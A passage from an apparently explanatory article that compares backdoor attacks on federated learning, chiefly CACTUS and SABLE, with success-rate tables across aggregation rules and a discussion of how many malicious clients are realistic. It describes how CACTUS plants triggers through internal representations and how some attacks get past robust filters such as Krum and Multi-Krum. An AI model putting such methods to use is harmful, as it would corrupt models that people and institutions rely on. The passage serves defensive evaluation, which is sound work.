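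The attack, also called CACTUS, starts with pairs of correctly labelled examples from the target class, such as portraits of black-haired people with and without sunglasses. The malicious node measures how the sunglasses change the network's internal representation of these people. It then adds the same change to the representations of clean portraits of other people and trains the model to classify the result as "black". The attack requires no pictures of blond people in sunglasses. Feng and Stiller designed the method for triggers that vary in position or duration, reasoning that the effect of such triggers inside the network may be more consistent than their appearance.

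It is odd to require this attacker to use correct labels, because the attacker controls the node's training and no other node can see the data. The constraint may make the attack harder without helping it evade an aggregation rule.

The experiments cover four kinds of data, each with a trigger of its own:

- In speech commands, the trigger is a cough mixed into the recording.
- In titles of Reddit posts about the war in Ukraine, which the model sorts by point of view, it is added wording about the source or the evidence.
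- In records of how a small computer behaves under various kinds of malware, the trigger moves five of 31 measurements towards their normal values.
- In CelebA portraits, it is a pair of edited sunglasses, with hair colour as the task.

Ten nodes, three of them malicious, were all connected to one another and trained for 20 rounds on IID data. The table shows the ASR at honest nodes, averaged over nine aggregation rules: four of the five that Herath and colleagues used (all but FilterFL), plus the median, Krum, FLTrust, DnC (another filter) and Sentinel (a rule built for decentralised learning).

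| Attack | Speech | Text | Malware records | Portraits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BadNets | 1.4% | 75.6% | 23.2% | 5.6% |
| SABLE | 0.4% | 66.0% | 16.1% | 4.9% |
| LP-Attack | 1.8% | 44.5% | 8.5% | 14.2% |
| Neurotoxin | 0.2% | 26.9% | 4.8% | 3.9% |
| Batman | 1.6% | 76.1% | 22.3% | 6.4% |
| CACTUS | 51.2% | 71.1% | 25.7% | 20.3% |

ASR varied widely between aggregation rules, which these averages don't show. On portraits, CACTUS had an ASR of between 32% and 46% under FedAvg, the median, the trimmed mean and FLTrust, but less than 4% under Krum, Multi-Krum, FLAME and Sentinel. More than half of the 14.2% average for LP-Attack, which concentrates on a few layers of the network, comes from Krum, where its ASR was 72.2%. SABLE had the highest ASR in two of the 36 combinations of rule and data: Krum on text, with 84.0%, and FLAME on malware records, with 26.3%.

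The figures for text and malware records are the hardest to interpret, because Feng and Stiller give the clean accuracy of an unattacked model but not its ASR. A trigger that makes malware look normal should fool some clean models too, and wording about sources may itself hint at a point of view. On portraits, several attacks had an ASR of only 3% to 5%. An attack is unlikely to push the ASR below its natural level, so a clean model's rate was probably no higher than that. Natural mistakes therefore probably account for little of SABLE's 84.5% in the original experiments. It also means that SABLE may have installed no backdoor in the later test on portraits.

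On portraits with ResNet-18, SABLE's ASR fell from 81.3% to 4.3% under FedAvg, from 86.5% to 4.9% under the trimmed mean, and from 84.5% to 2.9% under Multi-Krum. The settings differed in many respects, and the reason for the drop is not settled.

| | SABLE's original portrait experiments | The comparison with CACTUS |
|---|---|---|
| Who combines the models | One server | Each node, for itself |
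| Participants | Eight, two malicious | Ten, three malicious |
| Division of the data | Non-IID | IID |
| Labels on triggered training portraits | False | Correct, at least for CACTUS |
| How the sunglasses got there | An editing model that follows instructions | Inpainting within a mask around the eyes |
| Rounds of training | 200 in the related colour study | 20 |

Plain averaging filters nothing out, so filtering cannot explain SABLE's weak result under FedAvg. BadNets also averaged only 5.6% on portraits, although the original baseline, which was likewise ordinary poisoning, had reached 77.2% under FedAvg with a smaller share of malicious clients. The same problem therefore seems to have affected simple attacks in general. If every attack received only correctly labelled examples, that alone could explain the low results, since Turner and colleagues had found in centralised training that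 it is hard to teach a model a trigger using correctly labelled, otherwise unchanged images. But Feng and Stiller do not describe how they adapted SABLE, so this is a guess.

Training time may also explain the difference. On speech under FedAvg, CACTUS had an ASR of 3.7% after five rounds, 31.4% after ten and 95.4% after 20, so a slower attack might have needed more rounds. Learning rates could matter too, since *On Hyperparameters and Backdoor-Resistance in Horizontal Federated Learning* (2025) reports that raising honest clients' learning rate makes it significantly easier for a model to unlearn a backdoor. Because so many conditions differed at once, SABLE's 4.9% is evidence that the attack does not work everywhere, but it is little help in judging whether another team could reproduce the original results under the original conditions.

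On speech, CACTUS's success depended on how the data was distributed and how many nodes took part. Its average ASR was 51.2%, but strongly non-IID data (a Dirichlet parameter of 0.1) reduced that to 11.3%. The same change cut clean accuracy from 96.3% to 64.7%, so the model was learning poorly in general. With 30% of the nodes malicious in each case, the ASR was 33.7% in a network of 20 nodes and 6.0% in a network of 50. Clean accuracy with 50 nodes was still 92.0%, so poor training explains less of that fall. On malware records, however, the ASR with 50 nodes was 30.1%, a little higher than with ten. Feng and Stiller suggest that larger models drift further apart as a network grows, which would hinder the backdoor's spread.

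They also tried shortening the malicious updates to make the attack work better under Krum. On speech, this raised the attack success rate under Krum from 0.5% to 34.1%, but lowered it to 0.7% or less under each of the other eight rules. The trigger was the same cough throughout, so, as with the Southwest planes and the handwritten digits, changing the update determined whether the trigger worked.

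There seem to have been no other outside tests of SABLE by early October 2026, no reply from its designers and no defence aimed specifically at it. Related work has moved beyond images. *Robust and Personalized Federated Learning for Aircraft-Engine Prognostics* (2026) uses chosen sensor values as a trigger in a model that predicts engine wear, with a Krum-based filter at the server. It cites an attack by Foroughi and colleagues (2026) that poisons only a few layers and gets past Multi-Krum, the trimmed mean and FLAME with an ASR of up to 97%, and warns that its own filter would probably not withstand such an attacker.

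### How many malicious clients are realistic?

Both SABLE and CACTUS depend on a large malicious minority. In a separate experiment with ten clients, Herath and colleagues raised the malicious share from 10% to 40%, and SABLE's ASR rose steadily to 100% under FedAvg, the trimmed mean and Multi-Krum. At the lower shares, ASR was highest under Multi-Krum, so the filter was helping the attacker. The result at 40% counts less against Multi-Krum because Krum's proof doesn't cover that case. The proof requires $2f+2<n$, and with four malicious clients in ten both sides equal 10. CACTUS's average ASR on speech was 1.1% with one malicious node in ten and 51.2% with three.

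*Back to the Drawing Board* (Shejwalkar, Houmansadr and colleagues, 2021) estimates how many clients an attacker could control in working systems with thousands to billions of devices. It puts the limit at about 0.1% of clients if the attacker only poisons data, and about 0.01% if the attacker also alters the training or the update, which requires breaking into the device. SABLE and CACTUS both alter the training, and they assume the attacker controls 20% to 30% of clients, which is 2,000 to 3,000 times the 0.01% limit.

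Shejwalkar and colleagues base the argument on cost. Google's keyboard app, which trains its word predictions by federated learning, had about a billion installations, so an attacker would need 250 million phones to control a quarter of its clients. At the $25 per device they assume an attacker would pay, that comes to more than $6 billion, while 0.01% of clients would cost $2.5 million. They add that anyone able to control a double-digit percentage of clients, such as an insider at the app's maker, could probably take over the server as well, and would then not need to get past its aggregation rule. Two of the four authors worked at Google, which gave them unusual knowledge of such systems and also some interest in the conclusion.

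Experiments with eight or ten participants resemble a system in which a few hospitals or banks train a model together and all take part in every round. One dishonest hospital among eight makes up 12.5% of the clients. Shejwalkar and colleagues think an attacker is unlikely to control the training inside such an institution for long, because contracts bind the participants and professionals maintain their software. They consider poisoned data from the institution's customers or patients the more realistic danger.

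On that view, the baseline in SABLE's experiments may matter more than SABLE. The baseline needs only mislabelled pictures and ordinary training, yet on portraits with ResNet-18 its ASR was 77.2% under FedAvg and 52.1% under Multi-Krum. But an attacker would have to poison 30% of the portraits at two of the eight institutions. Staff there, unlike a federated server, can look at the data, and they might notice that every person in sunglasses was labelled "black".

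The limits on the share of clients an attacker can control apply equally to backdoors, since a phone costs the same to compromise whatever the purpose. The reassuring results in *Back to the Drawing Board* are harder to extend to backdoors. Shejwalkar and colleagues tested untargeted attacks, which try to lower a model's accuracy on all inputs, and found that within their limits these attacks reduced accuracy by less than one percentage point under robust aggregation. A backdoor has to change the model's answers on far fewer inputs. They acknowledge that simple false labels can insert a backdoor despite advanced defences but have no effect as an untargeted attack, even on an unprotected system. Neither *Back to the Drawing Board* nor the work on SABLE and CACTUS tested a semantic trigger with 0.1% of the clients.
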